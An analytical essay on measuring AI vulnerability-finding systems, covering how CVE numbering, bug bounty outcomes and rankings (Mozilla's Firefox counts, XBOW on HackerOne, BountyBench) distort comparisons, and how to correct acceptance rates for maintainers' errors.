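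Mozilla, which makes Firefox, numbers flaws differently depending on who found them. In early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla the 112 reports that Carlini and colleagues describe. Mozilla issued 22 CVE numbers for them and rated 14 of those flaws high severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Most of the other reports concerned bugs that weren't security problems.

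Mozilla's staff then used a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 security bugs, which they fixed in Firefox 150. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reported that the release notice credited only three CVE numbers to Claude. SecurityWeek inferred that many of the bugs were probably minor or didn't meet the threshold for a CVE.

That guess was reasonable but wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The three CVE numbers credited to Claude were for other flaws, which Anthropic's researchers had reported to Mozilla a couple of months earlier. Mozilla gives outside reports individual numbers.

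Mozilla usually groups the bugs that its own staff find. Firefox 150 had three such groups, one for each set of affected versions:

| CVE number | Bugs in the group |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 |

The groups contain 316 bugs in total, because Mozilla's staff also found some with other models and with older methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla's (2026) release notice credits named employees and the company's fuzzing team for these three groups, but not Claude. The notice lists 43 CVE numbers. If the other 40 cover one flaw each, Mozilla used 43 numbers for 356 flaws.

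By Firefox CVEs, the older of the two Anthropic models has 22 and Mythos has, at most, a share in three. These counts reflect who ran each model and submitted the findings. Mozilla's grouping of several flaws under one CVE number also departs from the recommendation that flaws get separate numbers if developers can fix them separately. Mozilla still gives outsiders more information than some other browser makers, which issue no CVE numbers for flaws they find themselves.

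GitHub issues CVE numbers for many open-source projects that keep their code on its site. A maintainer who drafts a security advisory there can request a number, but can also publish the advisory without one. This probably explains why Anthropic had counted 503 GitHub advisories but only 230 CVE records by November 2026. A CVE count would miss many cases in which a maintainer had publicly acknowledged a security problem.

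The maintainers of the video library FFmpeg have complained about CVE numbers they considered pointless. In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep reported a bug in the code that decodes video from *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 computer game. According to *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (It's FOSS), the bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames. TechSpot reported that FFmpeg's account posted the words "CVE slop" on 31 October.

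"CVE slop" is a different complaint from "AI slop" because the bug was real. FFmpeg's maintainers objected that a trillion-dollar company was using AI to search volunteers' code for security problems without supplying fixes. This is a good argument about who should do the work, but a weaker one about whether the bug is a vulnerability. Even if the victim doesn't play the game, an attacker could need only to send a malicious file in the old format to a program that still has the decoder switched on. Under the CVE rules, a vulnerability must have a security impact, but the affected feature doesn't have to be popular.

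### The same ten flaws, numbered four ways

Suppose an AI system finds ten flaws in a program, all affecting the same versions, and the developers fix each one with a separate change. Seven carry a realistic risk, while the other three require conditions that practically no user would meet.

| How the developers issue numbers | CVE numbers |
|---|---|
| One for every fix that might affect security, as for Linux | 10 |
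| One for every flaw with a realistic risk, as for curl | 7 |
| One for all the flaws that staff found themselves, as for Firefox | 1 |
| None for flaws that staff found themselves, as for some browsers | 0 |

The AI system has done equally well in every row. In the last two rows, the CVE count would rise if an outside company ran the same system and reported the flaws, because the developers would no longer treat them as their own discoveries.

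An evaluator can reduce this problem by counting flaws instead of CVE numbers, and by comparing AI systems only on the same projects. Counting flaws takes more work because the public records often don't list the flaws grouped under one number. Mozilla explained its three groups only after readers noticed that the CVE count didn't match its announcement.

### Searching for AI in the CVE totals

Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* tested whether the number of published CVEs is rising faster, as it should be if AI systems are finding so many flaws. Of the 100 CNAs that publish the most CVEs, only 24 showed a measurable acceleration in the previous 18 months. The others had held steady, declined, or continued a rise that had begun much earlier.

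The company, which analyses security data, used monthly counts because many CNAs publish in bursts. Microsoft, for example, releases most of its fixes on one day each month. The analysts fitted a segmented Poisson model, a standard way to look for a change in the growth of a count. In a simple version with one change, the expected number of CVEs in month *t*, written λ, follows

log λ = *a* + *bt* before the change, and log λ = *a* + *bt* + *c*(*t* − *k*) after it.

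*k* is the month of the change, *b* is the original growth rate and *c* is the change in that rate. If a CNA's output had been growing by 1% a month and began to grow by 5%, *c* would be positive. Adding changes to a model never makes it fit past data worse, so the analysts used the Bayesian Information Criterion, which penalises extra complexity, to choose between models.

Growth in the number of CVEs published by all CNAs sped up in October 2022, which Empirical Security considers too early for AI to be the cause. GitHub's CVE output rose around the end of 2025. VulnCheck, another large publisher of CVEs, had been accelerating since it started, so its growth probably isn't a response to AI reports.

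The analysts point out some of the model's weaknesses, but not all. It assumes that counts grow or shrink exponentially, which can't continue for long, and it works less well for CNAs that publish quarterly or irregularly. It also can't identify causes, since a CNA that hired more staff or widened its scope could show the same acceleration as one that received many AI findings. Mozilla's 271 bugs would hardly affect the model's results, because they added at most three CVE numbers to the total.

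*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, used a different count. It found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

Both findings can be correct, because a few large organisations can produce most of an increase while the typical CNA sees no change. Emberson also counted only severe flaws at notable organisations, which are the most likely to have early access to powerful models or to attract people who do. The 3.5-fold rise is therefore better evidence of a change at those organisations than of equally fast growth across the whole catalogue. Infosecurity Magazine reports a forecast by the analyst Jerry Gamblin of 70,135 CVEs for the whole catalogue in 2026, up 45.6% from 48,171 in 2025.

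Slow assignment could also hide some of AI's effect. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Ben Edwards of Empirical Security stressed that a discovery becomes a CVE only after people have reviewed and coordinated it. Many participants described backlogs, delayed CVE numbers and conflicts over which CNA was responsible.

According to the CVE Program's summary of his remarks, Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of last resort may have to decide on a public flaw with incomplete technical information. They depend on suppliers who know the product, but those suppliers may be too overloaded to check the finding in time. He also said that AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects and in components inside other software, where it can be unclear who should issue the CVE number. Sometimes several organisations have to agree on who issues it, and later transfer the record when the right owner is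 found.

MITRE doesn't give disputed cases extra resources. When a supplier's CNA declines to issue a number, MITRE adds the request to its other pending ones. It planned several improvements for the second half of 2026, including more automated forms and tools to help assess claims.

These delays affect projects unequally. curl's team can request a number from the CVE Program's system and get it almost instantly, while the maintainers of a small library may wait behind thousands of other requests. If an evaluator counts CVEs three months after a scan, an AI system that searched large, well-organised projects will look better than one that searched small ones, even if both found the same number of flaws. Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadlines start in January 2027 and will probably add to the pressure, because more flaws will become public before anyone has settled who should number them.

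### AI companies that number their own findings

The CVE Program has designed a six-month trial in which researchers at "frontier" AI companies, which build the most advanced models, can issue CVE numbers for flaws that their models find in other people's software. A formal review will follow. Companies could already become CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) for their own products, as Anthropic did on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026).

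CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence and validation by a human. It also restricts when a company may issue a number:

- If the supplier of the software is a CNA, the AI company may not issue one.
- If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the company has to work with that CNA, unless its terms and conditions make this impossible.
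- If the supplier isn't a CNA, the company has to tell it that it may get a number from any CNA it chooses. The AI company can issue and publish its own after 72 hours if nobody else has done so.

These restrictions would keep AI companies from assigning CVE numbers to flaws in curl, Firefox or Linux, but the companies could still do so for much other open-source software. A company with a disclosure policy like Anthropic's would usually wait longer than 72 hours before publishing anything, because that policy gives maintainers at least 30 days.

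The trial also forbids participating companies from assigning a number to a technically real flaw if the attack works only on an installation that the supplier doesn't support or that lacks "meaningful real-world security relevance". This resembles curl's reason for refusing a number in the leading-dot case. The rule could make these companies stricter than ordinary CNAs, whose rules recommend issuing a number when in doubt.

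However, the company has to make this judgment about its own model's findings. The CVE Program even suggests that the company use its AI for part of the work. One suggested prompt is for the model to assess whether an environment that allows the attack is "guaranteed or even likely". A model that has misunderstood how people use a program could write a mistaken report and then confirm that the report is relevant. The required human check may catch this, but the trial doesn't require the person to be independent of the company.

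Suppose an AI company finds a flaw in Larkspur, which isn't a CNA. An employee reruns the reproducer and agrees with the model's finding. The company writes to Larkspur's two maintainers, but they never reply. After the disclosure period, the company publishes the flaw under a CVE number that it issued itself. That number looks the same as one for a flaw the maintainers had studied for a week, even though nobody outside the company has judged the report.

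Cases like this may be common, because the CVE Program recommends that participants prioritize products whose suppliers are unresponsive or have no CNA. The recommendation makes sense for protecting users, who might otherwise never hear of these flaws. But companies that follow it would issue many of their CVE numbers for products whose maintainers are least likely to check them.

The arrangement has precedents. Security research firms have long issued CVE numbers for flaws that their own staff found, and curl's team issues them for flaws in its own program. But curl's maintainers gain nothing from a longer list of flaws, unlike an AI company that sells a vulnerability finder.

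Some checks limit abuse. A supplier can dispute a number after publication, and the programme can take away a company's right to issue them. A company that published many bad records would also harm its reputation, since each record names the CNA that issued it. These checks work best when a maintainer notices the record and has time to object.

The CVE Board discussed the trial on 19 August and emphasised that the trial operates within the existing rules. The Board also asked a small group to examine concerns about scope, duplicates and credit for discoveries, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day. The minutes don't name any participating companies.

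Evaluators can group such CVEs by who issued them. Suppose a company cites 200 CVEs, of which suppliers issued 120, MITRE issued 30 and the company issued 50. The 120 are verdicts from the people responsible for the software. The evaluator would have to look for confirmation of the 30 from MITRE, such as a supplier's advisory. The 50 are the company's own claims and should count as undecided until a maintainer responds.

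## What a bug bounty payment measures

A bounty payment is fairly good evidence that a finding is real, because the sponsor loses money if the report is false, whereas issuing a CVE number costs almost nothing. Nonpayment is much weaker evidence that a finding is wrong, because sponsors decline to pay for many correct reports.

Two prominent AI results in 2025 drew on bug bounty programmes. XBOW, an AI system that searches websites for vulnerabilities, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking, which depended on points rather than on how much sponsors had paid. The BountyBench benchmark scored AI agents in dollars, using the amounts of bounties that sponsors had already paid to other people.

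### From a report to a payment

A programme's scope lists the websites, apps or code that people may test, and often the kinds of flaw that qualify. It can also cap the severity rating a flaw can receive. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of the list for the company Palo Alto Software. A flaw could be rated critical on one of its sites, but no higher than medium on two others and low on a fourth. Three more sites were out of scope, and none of the seven was eligible for a bounty.

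The rules also restrict how people search. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, one programme removed the system because its rules didn't allow automatic scanners.

If a report qualifies, the sponsor usually pays only the first person who sent it, and sets the amount from a table of severities. Suppose a sponsor offers $800 for a MEDIUM flaw in Larkspur, the fictional image library, and $3,000 for a HIGH one. The reporter rated the colour-count flaw HIGH, but the maintainers settled on MEDIUM, so the reporter gets $800. If somebody else had reported the same flaw a day earlier, the reporter would get nothing for an equally accurate report.

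Sponsors and reporters often disagree at this stage. Sophos, a security company that offers up to $80,000 for a flaw, calls disputes over reproducibility, severity and scope "part of the territory" in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*.

### Correct reports that earn nothing

HackerOne records an outcome for each report and adjusts the reporter's reputation score based on that outcome. The table combines the definitions in HackerOne's *Report States* with the points in its *Reputation*.

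| Outcome | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged | The flaw is real and waiting for a fix | +7 |
| Resolved | The sponsor has fixed the flaw | +7 in total |
| Duplicate | The sponsor already knew of the flaw, or one fix covers several reports | +2, 0 or −5 |
| Informative | The information is valid but needs no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible issue or security effect | −5 |
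| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is abusive | −10 |

"Informative" is the hardest outcome to interpret. Programmes use it for out-of-scope flaws and for risks they have decided to accept, so the finder may have been right. But HackerOne also closes a report as informative if the programme asks for more information and the report makes no progress for 30 days, and some of those reports may be false.

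A duplicate is usually a correct finding, and the reporter can't always know that it is old, since the sponsor's staff may have found the flaw without telling anyone. HackerOne awards or deducts points for a duplicate based on what happened to the original report. If the original was resolved, the reporter normally gains two points for a duplicate sent before the original became public, but loses five for one sent afterwards, when they could have copied it. The reporter also loses five points if the original was marked "not applicable".

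Evaluators could use the same distinction. An independent duplicate of a confirmed report is a success if they are testing whether an AI system can find real flaws, but a failure if they are measuring how much the system added to what the sponsor knew. A duplicate of a rejected report is a failure in both cases.

### Reviewers' reasons and disagreements

Zheng and colleagues studied how reviewers reach these outcomes, using 9,942 reports that HackerOne had made public from 316 programmes. They counted 8,542 as valid and 1,400 as invalid. They also listed reasons for rejecting reports of one common type of flaw, the disclosure of information that should stay private. Some of these reasons are unrelated to accuracy. Reviewers rejected reports because the flaw was in another company's service or outside the programme's scope, or because a valid finding had too little impact to act on.

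The researchers then used language models to predict the verdicts. GPT-5 was right on 82% of the test reports, but about 86% of the reports were valid, so accepting every report would have been more accurate. GPT-5 recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. RoBERTa, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on HackerOne reports, was right on 88% overall and recognised 43% of the invalid ones.

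Public reports are also much better than those sponsors usually receive. Sophos says its ratio of valid to invalid reports has always been fairly low. If 15 of every 100 reports were valid, close to curl's rate in spring 2026, a model with GPT-5's error rates would accept about 75 of them, and only 14 of those would be valid. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator who wants to replace reviewers with a model should first test it on a realistic mix of valid and invalid reports.

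GPT-5's accuracy on information-disclosure reports fell from 78% to 70% when the researchers gave it the programme's list of eligible sites. When they instead showed it similar past reports with their outcomes and the reasons for any rejection, accuracy rose to 89%, and it caught 86% of the invalid reports. Reviewers seem to follow precedents that the list doesn't contain. However, some of the improvement may come from finding closely related reports. In the researchers' example, the system retrieved the report that the new one cited.

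Zheng and colleagues looked for inconsistency by finding 259 pairs of reports with very similar text but different outcomes. In 155 pairs (60%), the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome. The reverse happened in 66 pairs, and the reporters had equal reputations in the other 38. The study can't show how often reviewers disagree, because it left out similar reports that received the same outcome.

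The researchers suggest that reviewers may be more lenient toward people with a good record. They compare two nearly identical reports of clickjacking, in which a malicious page hides a real one and tricks the visitor into clicking its buttons. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem for a reporter with 8,342 points. Kubernetes marked the report from someone with 44 points as informative, because clicking couldn't change anything sensitive. The different outcomes might reflect bias or a real difference between the two websites. Experienced reporters may also be better at choosing flaws that matter, which wouldn't be apparent from similarly worded reports.

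A company with an established account could get more reports accepted than a new company with the same findings, either because of the account itself or because its staff know which findings to send. Both possibilities make it harder to compare AI systems by their accepted reports.

### XBOW's success rate

By late June 2025, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports to HackerOne programmes. The company published this breakdown:

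| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or pending | 158 |

The rows add up to 1,044, so about 16 reports are missing. Programmes had accepted 433 reports, counting both resolved and triaged ones, and had reached some verdict on 886. The success rate among those depends heavily on the duplicates:

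- If duplicates are failures, it is 433 / 886 = 49%.
- If they are left out, it is 433 / 678 = 64%.
- If they are successes, it is 641 / 886 = 72%.

Even the 72% figure may underestimate how often XBOW was technically right. The company says many of the reports marked "informative" went to programmes that excluded flaws in other companies' software, or whole types of flaw. Counting every informative report as correct would raise the rate to 96%. That is an upper limit, because HackerOne also uses the label for unanswered requests, and some duplicates may have matched rejected reports.

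If duplicates count as failures, the final rate for all 1,044 reports could be anywhere from 41% to 57%, depending on how the 158 undecided ones are resolved. XBOW's own figures contradict the claim in its announcement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners".

The severity figures may also include reports that programmes hadn't accepted. According to XBOW, programme owners classified its submissions over 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. That is 885 ratings, but programmes had accepted only 433 reports in total. If both sets of figures cover the same submissions, at least 452 ratings belong to reports that programmes had closed without accepting or hadn't yet decided on, so the 54 critical ratings may not all be for confirmed vulnerabilities.

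People were involved before and after the AI system's search. XBOW's staff helped interpret the programmes' rules and built a scoring system to choose promising targets. The AI system searched for flaws, and automatic "validators" checked what it found. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser, a validator opened the page and checked that the code ran. The security team reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required.

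XBOW can reasonably say that its system found the flaws by itself, but the success rate reflects both the system and its reviewers, because the company didn't publish how many findings the team discarded. The staff also closed most of the 36 "not applicable" reports themselves. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, put the system's false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. That range is compatible with the published breakdown, but outsiders would need the discarded findings to check it.

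### What the ranking rewards

HackerOne ranked XBOW by reputation. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* points out that XBOW never claimed to have earned the most money. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's bounties had so far brought in less than the system cost to run.

Under HackerOne's rules, a valid report earns seven points, and a paid one earns 10 to 50 more, depending on how the bounty compares with the programme's average. Someone who finds four minor flaws, each with the smallest bonus, earns 4 × 17 = 68 points, while someone who finds one exceptional flaw earns 57. A $1,000 bounty from a programme that usually pays little can also earn more points than a $5,000 bounty from one that usually pays a lot.

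Failed reports often don't lower a system's score. XBOW's 209 "informative" reports would have left its score unchanged, and so would any "not applicable" report that its staff closed before the programme did. A system that can produce plausible reports with little effort therefore has a big advantage in this ranking, as long as it avoids obvious mistakes.

HackerOne also publishes an Impact score, which is harder to raise through volume. HackerOne's *Signal and Impact* defines it as the average reputation per bounty, and it runs from 0 to 50. CyberScoop reported a score of around 17 for XBOW, apparently on this scale. A bounty somewhat below a programme's average earns 15 points, so XBOW's typical paid finding was probably of ordinary value. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW did very well on volume but not yet on business impact.

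In August 2025, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and would stop pursuing the ranking. He called the result proof that AI could perform "at the highest level of security research". The ranking can't support that conclusion, because many moderate findings can beat a few brilliant ones. It does show that XBOW could find real flaws in many live websites without seeing their source code, which few people would have expected a year earlier.

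Later rankings are hard to compare with XBOW's. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* (2025), Prins explained HackerOne's decision to separate companies from individuals. In July 2026, the security company FireCompass reported that its AI agents had reached the world's top three for about $5,000 a month, but the ranking covered only businesses in the US testing web applications. The position was also temporary, because HackerOne recalculates its rankings daily and resets them each quarter. The low cost is arguably more interesting than the ranking, but it would be more informative alongside a full list of outcomes like XBOW's.

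### BountyBench and the value of one large award

*BountyBench* (2025) rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 vulnerabilities that had earned bounties. In the detection task, an AI agent had to find a vulnerability and write an exploit that worked on the vulnerable version but failed on the repaired one. In the patching task, the agent received a description of the flaw and had to fix it without breaking the software. *BountyBench* scored each agent by its success rate and by the total of the original bounties for the tasks it completed.

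The best agent at detection, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model, found five of the 40 flaws, worth $3,720 in total. Three other agents found two each, but their totals were $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400. When agents find so few flaws, their dollar totals depend mostly on which ones they happen to find.

Bounties for discovery ranged from $40 to $30,485, so a single flaw can dominate. The largest bounty for a patch was $7,621.25, and all the patches that at least one agent completed were worth $14,793.50 together. If any agent earned the largest award, as seems very likely, it accounts for 52% of that total. The totals also imply which agents must have earned it:

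| Agent | Flaws patched | Total value | Value without the largest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 36 | $14,422 | $6,801 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | $11,285 | $3,664 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 20 | $4,420 | $4,420 |

By total bounty value, the Claude agent seems more than twice as good as the GPT-4.1 agent. Without one patch, its total falls below the GPT-4.1 agent's, although it still fixed more flaws.

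*BountyBench* reports that agents completed $69,508 worth of patches, but this total combines eight agents' results and counts a bounty again for each agent that patched the bug. The $14,793.50 total counts each bounty once. The agents could not have earned even that much, because a real programme would already have paid somebody else for the same bugs. *BountyBench* also notes that its figures leave out the extra work of satisfying reviewers.

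The benchmark is still worth using because the flaws came from real programmes, the exploits ran, and the difference between five flaws and none was informative. But an agent got no credit for finding a different real vulnerability, because the benchmark recognised only flaws that its researchers had added.

AI systems have since found far more of these flaws. In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses language models to write reusable search programs and then looks for working exploits. With GPT-5.5, it detected 44 of 46 BountyBench vulnerabilities (96%). Ordinary coding agents found 27 to 31, and the best earlier result the researchers knew of was 20%.

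These results aren't directly comparable with the 12.5% from 2025. Shakevsky and colleagues counted a detection when a system's finding matched the known flaw, whereas the original benchmark required a successful exploit. The flaws had also been public for longer, and the researchers acknowledge that models may remember them or look them up. Still, when a system finds 44 of 46 flaws, a dollar total can do little to distinguish it from a better one.

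### What sets the price

The dollar total measures ability only if harder or more dangerous flaws earn more. Sponsors' severity tables do set higher payments for more dangerous flaws, at least roughly. Difficulty matters less, because an easily found critical flaw can earn far more than a minor one that took weeks to discover. In BountyBench, patch bounties average about a quarter of discovery bounties. The largest patch bounty is exactly a quarter of its discovery bounty, so it doesn't separately measure how hard the patch was to write.

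Prices also depend on budgets. In May 2026, the Internet Bug Bounty cut its rewards for reports it had yet to pay. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, gives the amounts:

| Severity | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 |
| Low | $597 | $68 |

At least one researcher who had reported a medium-severity flaw months earlier received the reduced amount, though the flaw had not become less dangerous. The cuts also changed the ratios between payments. A critical flaw used to pay about 15 times as much as a low-severity one and now pays about 33 times as much, so even which of two AI systems ranks higher could depend on the payment table an evaluator used.

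The reward can also depend on who reports the flaw. GitHub (2026) introduced an invitation-only programme for researchers with a strong record, which pays $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, $20,000 for a high-severity one and at least $30,000 for a critical one. A commenter in *Restructuring GitHub's bug bounty program*, an online discussion, quoted the public rates as $250, $5,000 and $10,000. At those rates, an invited researcher earns three or four times as much as other reporters for the same flaw.

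Some changes in rewards do track how hard flaws are to find. Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and lowered its standard Chrome rewards, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*. The higher rewards were for flaws that AI has particular trouble finding. Prins had similarly advised sponsors to review their prices as AI improved at finding low- and medium-severity flaws.

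Bounty earnings can be a misleading measure of progress. If AI systems become good at finding one type of flaw, sponsors may pay less for it, and the systems' earnings could fall even as they find more. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the price list in advance, but it is simpler to count flaws by severity and report the dollar total separately, with and without the largest award.

### What payments add and leave out

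A bounty payment adds the most evidence beyond a maintainer's acceptance when the payer judges the report separately or has a lot to lose. A company that pays $20,000 for a flaw in its own product has a strong reason to check the report. The fund that once paid people for reporting flaws in curl did so after the project had published the flaw, so its payments added little evidence beyond the maintainers' verdict.

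A small payment is weaker evidence that a flaw is real, because checking a report can cost more than paying the reward. Contrast Security's estimate for reviewing AI findings works out at about $72 an hour, and the Internet Bug Bounty now pays $68 for a low-severity flaw. A sponsor might still check carefully to discourage false reports.

Payments also leave out many correct findings. curl and Node.js no longer pay, and Google's open-source programme has stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products. Most of the 303 XBOW reports that programmes had triaged but not fixed went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which generally accept reports without offering a bounty. Payments also miss flaws that sponsors exclude from a programme's scope, even though attackers aren't bound by it. Shakevsky and colleagues warn that maintainers sometimes dismiss flaws that attackers are already using.

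Suppose one AI system finds 20 real vulnerabilities. Eight are in projects that don't pay, three are out of scope, and other people have already reported four, so it receives five bounties. A second system searches only paying programmes and finds ten real vulnerabilities, two of which have already been reported, so it receives eight bounties. The second system earns more bounties with half as many real findings, mainly because of where its operators chose to look.

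## Estimating an AI system's accuracy from imperfect verdicts

Even if two AI systems search the same projects and every report gets a verdict, maintainers' mistakes can hide a large difference in the systems' accuracy. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that is sometimes wrong. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and researchers now apply it when one AI model grades another. An evaluator can also apply it to vulnerability reports, but must know how often maintainers misjudge each system's reports, which is hard to find out.

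### The correction

The formula treats the maintainers as a test and uses four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the share of the system's reports that are true. This is the system's precision, which the evaluator wants to know.
- *s* is the maintainers' sensitivity, the share of true findings they accept.
- *c* is their specificity, the share of false findings they reject.
- *q* is the acceptance rate, the share of all reports they accept.

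Accepted reports come from two groups. A share *p* of the reports are true, and maintainers accept *s* of those. The other 1 − *p* are false, and maintainers wrongly accept 1 − *c* of those. Together, this gives

*q* = *s*·*p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*).

Multiplying out gives *q* = (*s* + *c* − 1)*p* + (1 − *c*), and solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

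*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges. To estimate *s* and *c*, an evaluator needs a calibration set: findings whose true status is already known.

If maintainers never make mistakes, *s* and *c* are both 1, and *p* equals *q*. If *s* + *c* = 1, they accept true and false reports equally often, so their verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable close to that point. An error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimate of *p* by 1.2 points when *s* + *c* − 1 is 0.85, and by almost seven points when it is 0.15.

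The correction can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, because there are no detections to scale up. An evaluator would have the same problem if an overworked project rejected every report in a batch.

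The evaluator also has to decide what "true" means. If it means that the fault happens, a reproducer can settle many cases without the maintainers. If it means that the fault is a vulnerability under the project's own policy, the maintainers' decision nearly defines it. They can still misapply their policy, as when Stenberg confirmed a curl report and changed his mind within about a day. Under the second meaning, *s* and *c* describe how often a quick verdict matches the one the same maintainers would reach after a thorough examination.

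The formula assumes that every report gets a verdict. If some don't, the evaluator can apply it twice, first counting all the undecided reports as rejected and then counting them all as accepted.

### Two systems with almost the same score

In this invented example, two AI systems each send 100 reports to the same maintainers. Some true findings are easy to recognise, such as a crash that happens whenever someone opens a certain file. Others are hard, perhaps because the attack takes five steps and involves two components that different people look after. The maintainers accept 95% of the easy true findings but only 45% of the hard ones. They reject 95% of false findings.

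| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True findings that are easy to recognise | 54 | 40 |
| True findings that are hard to recognise | 6 | 40 |
| False findings | 40 | 20 |
| True findings accepted | 54 | 56 |
| False findings accepted | 2 | 1 |
| Acceptance rate (*q*) | 56% | 57% |

System B has a precision of 80% and system A has 60%, but system B's acceptance rate is only one percentage point higher. The maintainers' sensitivity, the share of true findings they accept, is 0.7 for system B and 0.9 for system A because more of system B's true findings are hard.

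The correction recovers both precisions if the evaluator knows the sensitivity for each system, giving 0.51 / 0.85 = 60% for A and 0.52 / 0.65 = 80% for B. An evaluator who uses an average sensitivity of 0.8 for both gets 68% and 69%, which is hardly better than comparing the acceptance rates.

Researchers often apply one pair of error rates to many cases. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers used these values to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and listed the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. For vulnerability reports, this assumption is least plausible when one system is much better than the other, because the better one will probably find more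 of the hard flaws.

Hard findings also limit the acceptance rate a system can reach. If every report is true, *p* is 1 and the acceptance rate equals *s*. A perfect system that found only hard flaws would have an acceptance rate of 45% with these maintainers, well below system A's. As AI systems run out of easy flaws to find in a program, their acceptance rates could stay flat or even fall while their precision improves.

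*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of ceiling when AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions were used to grade other models. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

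Maintainers have an advantage over these judges because they can recognise a flaw by running a reproducer, which is usually far easier than finding the flaw themselves. The ceiling should therefore be high for memory errors and other faults that a machine can demonstrate, but it is probably lower when the dispute is about whether an attack is realistic.

Even with the right values of *s* and *c*, small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator estimates both values separately for each system, using 50 true and 50 false findings. With 100 reports per system, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points for A and 22 for B, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the two systems are equally precise. Halving those margins would take four times as many of both reports and known findings.

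The evaluator can save some work by choosing the calibration findings well. For system B, almost none of the uncertainty comes from *c*, so extra true findings would narrow the confidence interval much more than extra false ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the calibration set between true and false findings to get a narrower interval.

Sometimes an evaluator knows only roughly how often the maintainers are wrong. If *s* is between 0.7 and 0.9 and *c* is between 0.9 and 1, system A's precision could be anywhere from 58% to 80%, and system B's from 59% to 81%. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so they don't show which system is more precise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more refined method for this situation, including a version in which the judge's error rates differ between groups of answers.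 Separating easy findings from hard ones would help here, but someone would first have to decide which findings are easy and which are hard.

### Filtering and unknown recall

Filtering findings before submission raises a company's confirmation rate, but it also discards real flaws. Suppose a scan produces 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are true. The company's staff check them and send the 99 they are most confident about, of which 90 are true. Precision rises from 20% to 91%, but the staff have discarded 110 of the 200 true findings, so recall among the candidates is 45%.

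If the staff had been less strict and sent 400 candidates, 170 of them true, precision would have been 43% and recall 85%. A strict filter probably also raises *s*, because findings that are easy for the company's staff to verify tend to be easy for maintainers too.

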